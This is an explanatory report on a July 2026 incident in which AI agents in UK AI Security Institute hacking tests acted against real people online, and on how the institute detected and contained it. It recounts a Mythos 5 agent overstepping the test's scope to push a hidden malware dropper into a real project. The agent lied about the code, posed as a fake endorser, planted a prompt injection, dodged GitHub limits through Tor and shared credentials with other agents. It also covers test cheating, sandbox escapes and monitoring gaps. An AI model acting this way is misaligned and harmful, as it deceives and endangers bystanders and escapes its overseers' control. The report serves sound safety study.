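# How the UK AI Security Institute Detected and Contained the July 2026 Mythos 5 Incident

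## How the institute tested AI agents for hacking ability before the incident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line and a web connection, to work through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. AISI had set these agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer (the person who decides which changes go in) to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The case drew attention largely because nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. AISI said it had never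 before seen unprompted deception of this severity aimed at a real person, as Liu and Gold reported for CNN in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*.

### The institute and its access to models

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier systems, the most capable AI models of the day, since November 2023. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, it tests leading systems before and after release and shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and institutes abroad.

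AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. The companies take part because an outside test can find weaknesses that their own staff missed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that independent testing helps it understand risks before it releases a model. A state body also has knowledge of national security threats that a private tester would lack. In return, AISI gets much more access than a paying customer. For its work on safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of how their protections work. AISI can also run a model with some of those protections off, and did so in July.

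### From the prompt to the flag

AISI began measuring hacking ability in 2023, first by asking chatbots questions and then with capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from human hacking contests. The tester hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated system, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it, for example by taking a compiled program apart or exploiting a security hole. Scoring is simple because the tester only has to check whether the agent produced the right string.

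Models got good at these puzzles quickly. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests one skill, while a real intrusion requires dozens of linked steps across many machines. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem said that adapted public puzzles were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced systems, and that they poorly represented defenders watching a network. AISI therefore started to build its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with a mix of operating systems and a realistic layout.

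One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. AISI cautioned that this result might not fully carry over to the real world, because its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alarm. The lack of a penalty makes a range easier to attack, and it also means that nothing in the exercise itself discourages an agent from being reckless.

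A run, meaning one attempt by one agent at one challenge, starts with a written prompt. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt for the July test cast each agent as a cybersecurity expert playing capture-the-flag. The agent had to break into three linked simulated environments, the last of which led to the flag. AISI also listed in the prompt which range networks the agent could attack and several systems it had to leave alone. A reader commenting under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) pointed to a line telling the agent not to give up if its first approach failed, and to "try different methods and tools".

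The agent works in a loop. It writes a command, the machine runs it and returns the output as text, and the model chooses its next command. The transcript records all of this, along with any reasoning the model writes down. A long run produces more text than a model can hold at once, so the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent continues from there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls this step compaction, and AISI used it in the July runs. A run can end when the agent finds the flag or runs out of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Testers limit how much work an agent can do by capping its tokens, and each attempt at "The Last Ones" had a budget of 100 million.

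### The evaluation of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran the evaluation that went wrong partly to compare a new range it had built, DL-v2, with an existing one, DL-v1. The evaluation covered seven models and 122 runs across the two ranges, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 made 43 of the runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35, and five models that AISI did not name made the other 44. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Mythos 5 was deployed in June, so it was less than two months old at the time. AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" came from only ten runs, and an unusual behaviour has more chances to appear in 43 runs than in ten.

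Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. AISI used these machines as sandboxes, its word for isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach during a test. They were meant to keep the agents away from the rest of AISI's infrastructure.

AISI also deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block a model from helping with an attack.

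AISI gave the models internet access and turned off their classifiers because it wanted to know the most that a model could do in the hands of a capable attacker. Such an attacker has an internet connection and downloads whatever tools the job needs. A test with the classifiers on measures them as much as the model, and classifiers can fail. In February 2026 AISI had itself published an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems, so it had good reason to ask what an attacker could do after getting past the classifiers. AISI described both settings as common practice in frontier testing and stressed that the public cannot get the models in this configuration.

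Turning off the classifiers seems to me well justified, given what the test was for. The case for open internet access is weaker, because AISI gave the agents more access than its stated reason required. An agent can download a scanner without being able to open accounts, send email or post comments. Jakub Narębski, another commenter on Schneier's post, made roughly this point, arguing that the agents presumably needed to read from the internet but should not have been able to write to it. That line is harder to draw in practice, because GitHub, where many developers publish security tools, is also where they talk and review each other's code. Still, a tester can supply the tools in advance or allow downloads only from a short list of addresses.

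AISI had no such limit in place. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute. But nothing comparable separated the agents from systems outside the institute. In *Incident Report*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) wrote that he was most surprised by the absence of "any form of network sandboxing at all". AISI's account supports him on outbound traffic. The institute said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict an agent's traffic but had not done so in its cyber ranges, where it asked agents to hack. It said it was now adding the controls there.

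That left the prompt as the only limit on what the agents did outside the simulated network. OpenAI reported that AISI meant the authorised area to end at the edge of that network, but never told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI did not rule out social engineering either, which is the manipulation of people into giving access or help. It said such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. The institute was therefore relying on the models to infer that strangers on the internet were not part of the exercise. In some runs, the prompt was also wrong for the range, which made the task look unsolvable.

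### What AISI knew by 25 July

On 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which gave evidence that models often do not keep to the limits of a task. The paper defined cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or breaks its explicit rules, and that helps reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive. To measure cheating, AISI had a language model read the full record of each run in its cyber evaluations and label the runs in which the agent tried to cheat. The researchers checked this monitor against cases they had found by hand, and treated its counts as a lower bound because it could miss some attempts.

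Every model in the study tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was about to test again, was 12.6%. No figure was published for Mythos 5. Agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer. When asked about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

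AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. But it warned in the same study that the consequences could grow even if the rate stayed flat, since a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect.

In hindsight, one case in the study looks similar to the July 2026 incident. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure from there. This set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage and leaked no information, though AISI conceded that it could have succeeded against a less secure design. AISI then strengthened its own systems but reported no change to the internet access that had let the model reach the outside service.

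The warning was limited because in that case, as in the rest of the study, the agents sought answers or targeted AISI's own machines, and the published results showed no agent deceiving or attacking a bystander. AISI later said it had not anticipated that agents would use their internet access against real people, which is consistent with the study. It is harder to see how the institute could have been confident that the agents would stay inside the range.

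On the same day, 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had got out onto the internet and, as *AI Safety* (2026) recounts, compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents escaped an environment meant to be closed, which AISI's agents did not need to do, but the incident showed that an agent seeking a test flag would attack a real company to get it. On 7 July AISI had published an account of an exercise in which it used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform. One basic commercial alerting system there, set up as in the live platform, flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event.

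Much of AISI's published work on containment that year instead examined what an agent could do to its sandbox, the barrier between the agent and the institute. In March, AISI released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In April, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* showed that an agent inside a sandbox could identify AISI by name and infer who was operating it.

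AISI has since accepted this criticism. It wrote that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgement was reasonable in 2024, when the best models could barely complete a beginner's hacking task, because an internet connection adds little danger to an agent like that. By the spring of 2026, AISI was reporting that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish alone was doubling every few months. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the April figure, and solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved, as Yellow reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Although AISI was measuring this growth more closely than almost anyone, it started the new evaluation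 on 25 July with the connection still open.

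## 25 to 28 July: what the agents did, and the outsiders who noticed

The most serious run involved a single Mythos 5 agent on DL-v2, the newer of the two ranges. AISI's technical report on the incident (INC-2026-07-28-01) gives a 34.5-hour timeline of the run, which Willison described on his blog. During the run, the agent focused on a real software project that it wrongly connected with its task, tried to get malicious code into it, and then argued in public with a student who had spotted the code.

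### A mistaken target

According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post that retells the technical report, the agent could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub for names associated with the range's fictional setting. It found a repository (an online folder for a project's code) whose name happened to contain one of the range's keywords. Activity around that project led the agent to a second developer. This developer's email domain happened to match an entry in the network records on the agent's own machine, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Neither developer had anything to do with AISI or the test.

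Based on these two matches, the agent planned to tamper with software that one of the developers maintained, wait for a machine inside the range to install the tampered version in an automatic update, and then take over that machine. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches the victim through software the victim already trusts. The Hacker News judged every step of the agent's reasoning wrong. A human tester with the same hunch could have asked a colleague whether these developers were part of the exercise, but the agent went ahead on the basis of a keyword and a domain name.

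The faulty prompt may have pushed some agents to go outside the range. Some agents working on DL-v2 received the prompt written for DL-v1, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), and Chaos Labs describes a configuration error that put the intended entry point out of bounds. An agent that believes it can't use the intended entry point has a reason to look for another. But AISI also saw agents go outside the range when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the error can explain only part of what happened.

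### The pull request and the false names

Before approaching anyone, the agent gathered what public information it could find about both developers, confirmed that one of their email addresses was live, and used the timestamps of past code changes to estimate when its target would be online.

The agent then used a GitHub account called miraholt31 to submit a pull request to the project, a network-scanning program. A pull request is a proposed code change that anyone can submit, and it becomes part of the software if the maintainer merges it. The agent presented its change as a fix for a crash. The fix worked, but the change also included a hidden "dropper", a small program that installs other malicious software on a machine. The agent commented that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready to merge.

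A working fix helps hide malicious code, because a maintainer who sees that the change stops the crash has less reason to read every line. If the maintainer had merged the first version, the malicious code would have reached more people who had no part in the test: anyone developing the program and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the installer.

While waiting for an answer, the agent opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report, on another of the maintainer's projects. In it the agent hid a prompt injection, which is text written to get another AI system to follow the instructions it contains. SC Media reports that the target was the maintainer's copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so one Anthropic model was trying to hijack a product built on another. The agent also left a message, made to look as if an automated tool had written it, falsely stating that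 the pull request had been approved and only needed to be merged. It intended this message for whichever AI agent read the page next.

The agent also wrote to both developers directly. The diagram Willison described lists emails sent under invented identities and five file transfers. AISI found that some messages carried harmful files, while others relied on persuasion alone. According to SC Media, the agent was trying to infect the developers' computers and get their GitHub credentials, which would have let it merge the pull request itself.

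That last aim gave the pull request a second purpose. Persuading the maintainer still required a person to say yes, but with the maintainer's credentials the agent would not have needed anyone's consent. It pursued both routes at once, which fits AISI's description of a system that kept looking for any way through and treated people as another part of the problem.

### A student in Texas

The person who stopped this was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships over the summer and was on GitHub to build a better portfolio. AISI's report called him only "PERSON_C". Reuters told his side on 20 August, after checking it against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and Carrier Management republished the story.

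Demir was looking for projects that might need help when he came across the pull request from miraholt31. He read it and posted a warning on the project's page that the pull request contained "a hidden malware dropper". While investigating, he also found the booby-trapped bug report on the maintainer's other project.

Through the miraholt31 account, the agent insisted that its change did not download or run anything. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as replying "I don't think your warning is fair" to the project's maintainer, though the warning came from Demir.

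The agent then rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, as The Record reported, and changed its story, saying the malicious part had been left behind by accident from private testing. It claimed to have corrected the mistake, but *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, reports that it had swapped in a new malicious version. The Hacker News counted three versions, with each new one replacing its predecessor after someone had exposed it. The agent kept asking the maintainer to merge the code throughout.

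The agent behind the miraholt31 account then joined the discussion from a second account, as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program. "Brandt" wrote that she had reviewed the code herself and found no malware. The agent replied as miraholt31, thanking her for "the independent verification".

The second account is much harder to explain as a mistake than the false denial. After a day or more of compaction, an agent might lose track of what it had put in its own code and so deny it in error. But AISI's diagram includes a summary of the model's reasoning from just before the endorsement, in which the agent planned to post it a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The quoted words come from the summary, not the model's full reasoning, but an agent has no use for that delay unless it wants readers to believe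 that two separate people are talking. AISI called its evidence mixed on whether the agent thought those readers were real.

The performance nearly convinced Demir, who told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He had taken both accounts for people. He said he believed his opponent was human because it was plainly lying to him, and he had not thought an AI could lie to real developers.

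He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him assess the code, and its answer supported his suspicion. SC Media reports that he also ran the code in his own sandbox. AISI similarly describes an unnamed member of the public who opened the suspect code in a secure, isolated environment.

When the tester ran the code, the agent briefly gained full control inside the tester's container, an isolated compartment on a computer, according to Chaos Labs. It explored the container, tried to secure lasting access, and watched for GitHub credentials but got none. AISI found no sign that it had reached anything beyond the container. Someone who ran the same code directly on an everyday laptop, with their accounts logged in, could have fared much worse.

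The timing of the test within the dispute is uncertain. AISI's diagram groups it with the agent's attacks to get its code merged, and shows the public argument in a separate panel. SC Media places the test after Demir had started to doubt himself. If SC Media has the order right, the test helped him keep to his view. If the test came earlier, he already had good evidence when the two accounts began trying to change his mind, so their effect on him looks more impressive.

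The maintainer eventually sided with Demir and closed the pull request "for security reasons". AISI reports that the agent considered continuing under a new identity.

The archived messages show that Demir raised the alarm about the malicious code and that the maintainer came round to his view. AISI's public summary credits a human maintainer with both catching the code and refusing it. The refusal was the maintainer's, and it was the decision that counted. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is not known what would have happened to the pull request without Demir's warning. The maintainer might have read the code closely and found the dropper unaided, or might have accepted a tidy bug fix with a friendly endorsement under it.

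AISI had not arranged any of this as a safeguard. Demir had no role in the project and found the pull request only because he was looking for work to put on his résumé. AISI acknowledged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

Piergiorgio Ladisa, a supply-chain security researcher, told Reuters that human hackers had tried to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code in at least one earlier case. But the experts Reuters consulted were struck by how the agent behaved after Demir had caught it. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that it had crossed from autonomous hacking into "interactive deception". The agent's replies played on Demir's worry about accusing a stranger unfairly, a tactic that would not work on a malicious-code scanner. Ladisa was concerned about scale, because a human attacker has to spend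 hours keeping up a false identity and answering objections, while agents could do the same on a great many projects at once.

### Accounts and messages passed between runs

Other agents in the evaluation also took actions on the open internet, though less serious ones. Their most unusual behaviour was helping each other.

Each agent was supposed to start from nothing and solve the challenge alone, but all of them could use GitHub and see anything the others published there. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it was leaving behind. Later agents found and used these.

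Chaos Labs reports that, in a run separate from the attack on the network scanner, a Mythos 5 agent created 145 GitHub repositories, 33 software releases and four GitHub organisations, which are shared accounts for teams. The agent also published an access token, which works much like a password. Agents in other runs used the token to take control of the account and turned a shared repository into a message board. Chaos Labs writes that the agent "exposed" the token, which could describe an accident, but AISI's mention of instructions for reuse suggests that at least some of the sharing was intentional.

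The agents' messages to one another contained credentials and working instructions, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security company NSFOCUS. One agent wrote rules of engagement for the others, reminding them that they were all drawing on the same limited allowance of GitHub requests and asking them to share any solution they found.

Chaos Labs calls this a "swarm", although it complains about dystopian talk of AI swarms in the same post. The word suggests more organisation than the evidence supports. The agents had no common command, and AISI describes nothing like a standing group with its own aims. They were all pursuing one task, most likely with similar searches, and some found notes that an earlier agent had left for later ones.

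If an agent can inherit an account from another run, shutting down the first run does not end its influence, because the account and its contents stay online for the next agent to find. Sharing also undermines the success rates across the runs, which are meaningful only if the attempts are independent. An agent that starts with another agent's account and notes is taking an easier test than the one AISI designed.

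GitHub also noticed something wrong. SC Media reports that it suspended an agent's account after the agent created several malicious repositories, and that the agent appealed to get the account back. GitHub would not have learned from the suspension that a British government institute was running the account.

Code from the repositories also ran on GitHub's machines. Chaos Labs reports that Dependabot, a GitHub service that keeps a project's outside components up to date, processed material from the agent's repositories in at least 53 of its containers. GitHub designed those containers to run untrusted code in isolation, so this was not a break-in, but the company had not agreed to take part.

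### The GPT-5.6 Sol run

Only one of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the test's scope, and it depended on the published access token that a Mythos 5 agent had left behind. Chaos Labs again gives the fullest description. The Sol agent recovered the token and used it to enter the account that the Mythos agent had created. It then signed up with outside internet services and used them to make a malicious server on its own test machine reachable from the internet. AISI counted two unsanctioned actions in this run.

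No account of the run mentions Sol inventing a person or writing to anyone under a false name, which is very different from how the Mythos 5 agent treated Demir and the maintainer. But Sol still clearly stepped outside the range. It used credentials that did not belong to it and opened a path from the public internet to one of AISI's test machines.

It is difficult to say from one run what Sol would have done without the inherited token. It might have opened its own account, as Mythos 5 agents did, or it might have stayed inside the range if it had not found a working login. The run does show that an agent built on an OpenAI model found and used a token that an agent built on an Anthropic model had posted on a public page, with no other arrangement between them.

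### Whether the warning came before the alert

AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the agent had submitted its pull request. Demir's warning may have prompted the behaviour that gave the agent away, but the evidence does not establish this.

Two sources cover the timing, but neither shows whether Demir's public warning came before AISI's alert. The timeline that Willison described marks the opening of the pull request and the warning, but not the alert. AISI's public account dates the alert to the morning of 28 July and gives no time for the warning. The agent answered Demir during its run, and AISI had ended every run within an hour of the alert, so the warning came either before the alert or less than an hour after it. It probably came before,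 given everything the agent did in reply, although an agent works fast and could have done a good deal of arguing in an hour.

The causal link between Demir's warning and the alert is weaker still. AISI attributes the Tor traffic to the agent behind the pull request and says the agent was trying to get past restrictions on GitHub. The Hacker News and SC Media connect the use of Tor more specifically with creating GitHub accounts. The agent needed one account to submit the pull request and another to pose as Lena Brandt, and Reuters reports that it created the Brandt account in response to Demir. His warning therefore led indirectly to the alert if the flagged traffic came from setting up the Brandt account, but not if it came from setting up the first one. AISI's monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, so the time of the alert does not show which account the traffic came from.

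Demir believed he had caught a human hacker. He learned that AISI was involved only when it contacted him, so he could not have tipped it off.

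## 28 July: the network alert and the first hour of containment

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines through Tor. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself for trouble. Data leaving a government system this way looks first like theft, and a security team could not tell from the alert alone that an AI agent was responsible. The staff running the evaluation could recognise this because they knew what they had asked the agents to do. AISI reports that they began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

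They quickly found that the agent had opened a malicious pull request on a real, public project. Until then, the problem might have been only odd traffic, which is common in hacking tests. The pull request put people outside the institute at risk because it was waiting for a stranger's approval. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

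### Why Tor traffic stood out

A computer normally connects directly to a website, which receives the computer's network address. Tor instead sends the traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays, usually three, with a layer of encryption for each. The website receives only the last relay's address, so its owner can't tell where the visitor is.

This hides the user from the website they visit. It does much less to hide the use of Tor from whoever runs the user's network, because the traffic still has to cross that network to reach the first relay. The addresses of most relays are public, so a monitoring system can check outgoing connections against a list of them. AISI's post does not describe the rule that raised its alert, but rules of this kind are common and take little effort to set up.

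AISI could learn far less from ordinary web traffic. The agents had good reason to visit GitHub for tools, and downloading a scanner and uploading malware both involve an encrypted connection to the same site. Monitoring at the network's edge can record the destination, the time and the amount of data, but not what the agent wrote. An alert for every visit to GitHub would have gone off throughout the evaluation, and staff would soon have ignored it.

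Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* explains that the traffic looked strange because the agents already had legitimate internet access, so none of them needed Tor to fetch a tool.

The agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and the Tor traffic set off the first alarm at AISI. GitHub's defences against abuse therefore indirectly exposed the agent. If GitHub had let it do everything it wanted from AISI's own network address, it would have had little reason to use Tor, and AISI credits no other alert with the discovery. The agent's emails, file transfers and argument with Demir had not led AISI to investigate. Other network activity was unusual too. SC Media reports that agents also used other proxy services when creating false accounts, and opened hidden pathways that made malicious tools on the test machines reachable from the internet.

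AISI deserves credit for having the alert in place and acting on it at once, but the alert went off only because the agent used a conspicuous tool. If the agent had attacked the same developers from a single GitHub account over an ordinary connection, it might have carried on until its run ended.

### What the containment measures achieved

AISI ended all the runs, although the first search had found the malicious pull request in only one. After that, no agent could send another email or post another comment. Ending them all was the right decision because other agents had also gone outside the test, and some were using accounts and notes that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

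Programs that an agent has started can keep running after the agent stops. The malicious server on the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's machine, for example, didn't need further commands from the model. Isolating the machine cuts its network connection and, unlike wiping it, preserves its contents for investigators.

Suspending access to the models stopped anyone at AISI from setting off the same behaviour elsewhere. According to SC Media, the suspension applied across all of AISI and covered Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found unsanctioned actions by only two of the four, Mythos 5 and Sol. AISI described the group as "the most capable models", which suggests that it chose them for their ability and did not wait for evidence that each one had taken such actions.

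The suspension was sensible because nobody yet knew that morning whether the cause was one model, one faulty prompt or a weakness common to many advanced agents. Without it, another team could have launched a test with the same settings while the first team was still reading transcripts. But any other work at AISI that needed those models had to wait. AISI's one-hour figure covers the runs and the machines, and AISI gave no separate time for the suspension in its post.

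Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises testers to prepare for this kind of response by practising emergency shutdowns, making sure that operators can isolate systems, and giving agents short-lived credentials that the testers can revoke quickly. Revocable credentials would have solved only part of AISI's problem, because the agents had registered their own accounts with outside services, and AISI could not cancel those by changing its own passwords.

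### What stopping the machines could not undo

The material that the agents had already sent or posted remained after the machines went offline. The emails and files had gone to real developers, and AISI could not recall them. A developer who opened a harmful file that afternoon could still have infected a computer.

The prompt injection in the bug report was a similar problem, because it might work on the next coding assistant that opened the page. One agent had also published an access token, and anyone who found it could try to use the account until somebody revoked the token.

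AISI told GitHub about the malicious activity, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had interacted with. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. According to SC Media, those it contacted included the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI had notified GitHub by 4 August, when it published its account, but the account does not date each step. Some of the harmful material may have stayed available for days after AISI stopped the agents.

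The one-hour figure therefore measures only how long AISI took to prevent further actions by its agents. It excludes the time outsiders remained exposed to the earlier actions, which mattered more to a developer with a malicious file in their inbox.

### Days to detect, one hour to contain

Security teams commonly measure the time to detect an incident, from the first unwanted action until a person or automated system notices it, and the time to contain it, from then until the team has stopped the activity. AISI contained the incident in about an hour, but its time to detect is unclear because the sources disagree on the start date.

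The first action should be dated to 25 July, the date AISI gives both in its post and in the passage of its technical report that Willison quotes. In both places the date refers to the unsanctioned activity itself, not the opening of the evaluation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) says the actions began on 26 July, but it is a secondary source that lists AISI's post among its reports, and it offers no separate evidence for the later date. Converting from British to American time doesn't explain the difference, because that could only move the date earlier.

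AISI's post dates the alert to the morning of 28 July without giving an hour. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, AISI took between 54 and 84 hours to notice the first action. The shortest estimate runs from the end of 25 July to 6 a.m. on 28 July, and the longest from the start of 25 July to noon on 28 July.

The timeline of the most serious run is 34.5 hours long, and AISI had ended every run within an hour of the alert. That run had therefore been going for at least 33.5 hours when the alert came, unless the last hour of the timeline includes something the agent started that continued after the run ended, which nothing suggests. The agent spent the early part of the run looking for a way into the simulated network before it attacked anyone, so the time to detect the attack itself was shorter than the run's age at the alert.

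Using the range for the evaluation as a whole, containment took less than 2% of the time between the first action and the last shutdown. Halving the response time would have saved half an hour, while halving the detection time would have saved more than a day. Risky Bulletin's complaint that AISI realised far too late and AISI's satisfaction with its first hour are both fair, because the first concerns detection and the second concerns containment.

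### Monitoring the traffic and monitoring the agent

AISI acknowledged that general monitoring had picked up the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The two kinds of monitoring differ in speed and in what they can examine.

Network monitoring can detect a machine sending data to a Tor relay, but not an agent's decision that a stranger's software is part of its exercise. The agent's messages and commands reveal much more about such decisions. AISI was recording both in transcripts, but its staff consulted the transcripts only after the network alert showed them where to look.

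SC Media reports that AISI lacked "synchronous" monitoring by a language model for every action. In a synchronous system, the agent proposes a command and waits while a second model checks it against the limits of the test. The system then runs the command, blocks it or passes it to a person. An asynchronous system lets the agent continue while the second model reviews its actions shortly afterwards. This is faster and cheaper, but the monitor may flag a harmful action only after the agent has taken it.

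A synchronous monitor that understood the scope of the test could have stopped the agent just before it submitted its malicious pull request, so the maintainer would not have seen it. A monitor running a few minutes behind would have left the pull request online for that long. AISI's network monitoring had nothing unusual to detect, because the agent submitted the pull request over a normal connection to GitHub.

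Checking every action takes time and computing power, which add up over a run of more than a day. Monitoring a hacking test is also difficult because nearly everything the agent does would look malicious anywhere else. The monitor has to determine whether the target is in scope, and AISI's instructions had left part of the scope unstated.

For its study of cheating, AISI had already used a language model to check past runs. The July evaluation needed a similar check while the agents were still working. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI later built a real-time monitor.

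Until the alert, the main safeguard against worse behaviour was the model's own restraint, which testers can't rely on to carry over from one run to another. Risky Bulletin, drawing on AISI's technical report, says that Mythos 5 stopped itself from attacking PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. But the agent continued its other attacks. In a separate test run for Anthropic, the same model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI. When Anthropic later altered the transcript of that incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

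### How the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents came to light

AISI took at most three and a half days to detect the incident, which looks fairly short compared with the detection times in other testing incidents that became public that summer. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff "didn't notice for weeks" after a group of models stopped simply answering the questions in a hacking test. That story, which the AI Incident Database includes in its entry on the AISI case, dates the behaviour to the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face.

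According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, which went on for four and a half days. That is more than 160 an hour, so even a one-hour response would have left time for many more actions. The agents had two ways in and a shared credential with full administrator rights, and they controlled the operation entirely through public services. Their use of public services created the same difficulty that AISI had with GitHub, because traffic to a familiar public service stands out less than Tor traffic.

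The agents also coordinated on a message board they had set up without permission. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) places the board in the file-sharing system of Artifactory, a product companies use to store software packages. OpenAI could have found evidence of the agents' plans on the board, much as AISI could in its transcripts. As its title indicates, IANS Research's reading of OpenAI's 37-page account emphasizes how OpenAI handled the incident as well as how the agents got out.

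Outside researchers have examined the agents more closely than OpenAI's response. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying events from 26 June to 13 July. That period included activity leading up to the attack, so there were signs to find before the agents reached Hugging Face. But METR (2026), the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, notes that the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

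After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and discovered intrusions that had gone unnoticed for months. Risky Bulletin reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations, one of them a cybersecurity company. The models had got out of a test environment at Irregular, an outside security firm, as had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 during the same test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's systems.

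A search like Anthropic's can find an attack that never set off an alarm, provided the tester has kept the transcripts. But by then the runs are long over and the people affected have gone months without a warning, so it is too late for containment in AISI's sense. AISI's alert came while its evaluation was still running, so AISI could still stop it.

AISI has since begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour. An agent that misbehaved in an earlier test without using Tor might never have set off an alert.

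## 28 July to 4 August: counting 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs

More urgently, AISI had to work out what had happened in the evaluation it had just stopped. On the morning of 28 July, its staff knew of one malicious pull request in one run. By 4 August, they had counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

### How AISI reviewed the July runs

Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the software security company Socket, that the transcripts contain 212,840 messages, or roughly 1,700 per run. Someone who spent ten seconds on each message would need almost 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. AISI published its account after one week. It did this by screening the transcripts automatically before experts analysed them by hand, as Chaos Labs describes.

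A reviewer can easily dismiss a false alarm from such a screen, but may never look at a passage it failed to flag. For that reason, AISI treated the results of automated screening as a minimum in its earlier study of cheating, and the figure of 19 should be read the same way. Some of the July cases did make others easier to find, because a reviewer who knows an account name or the text of an access token can search for every other run in which it appears.

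AISI also counted the actions itself, and the failure occurred in its own test. On 4 August, it said it intended METR to carry out an independent review. In November, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for that review.

### The search of 40,000 older transcripts

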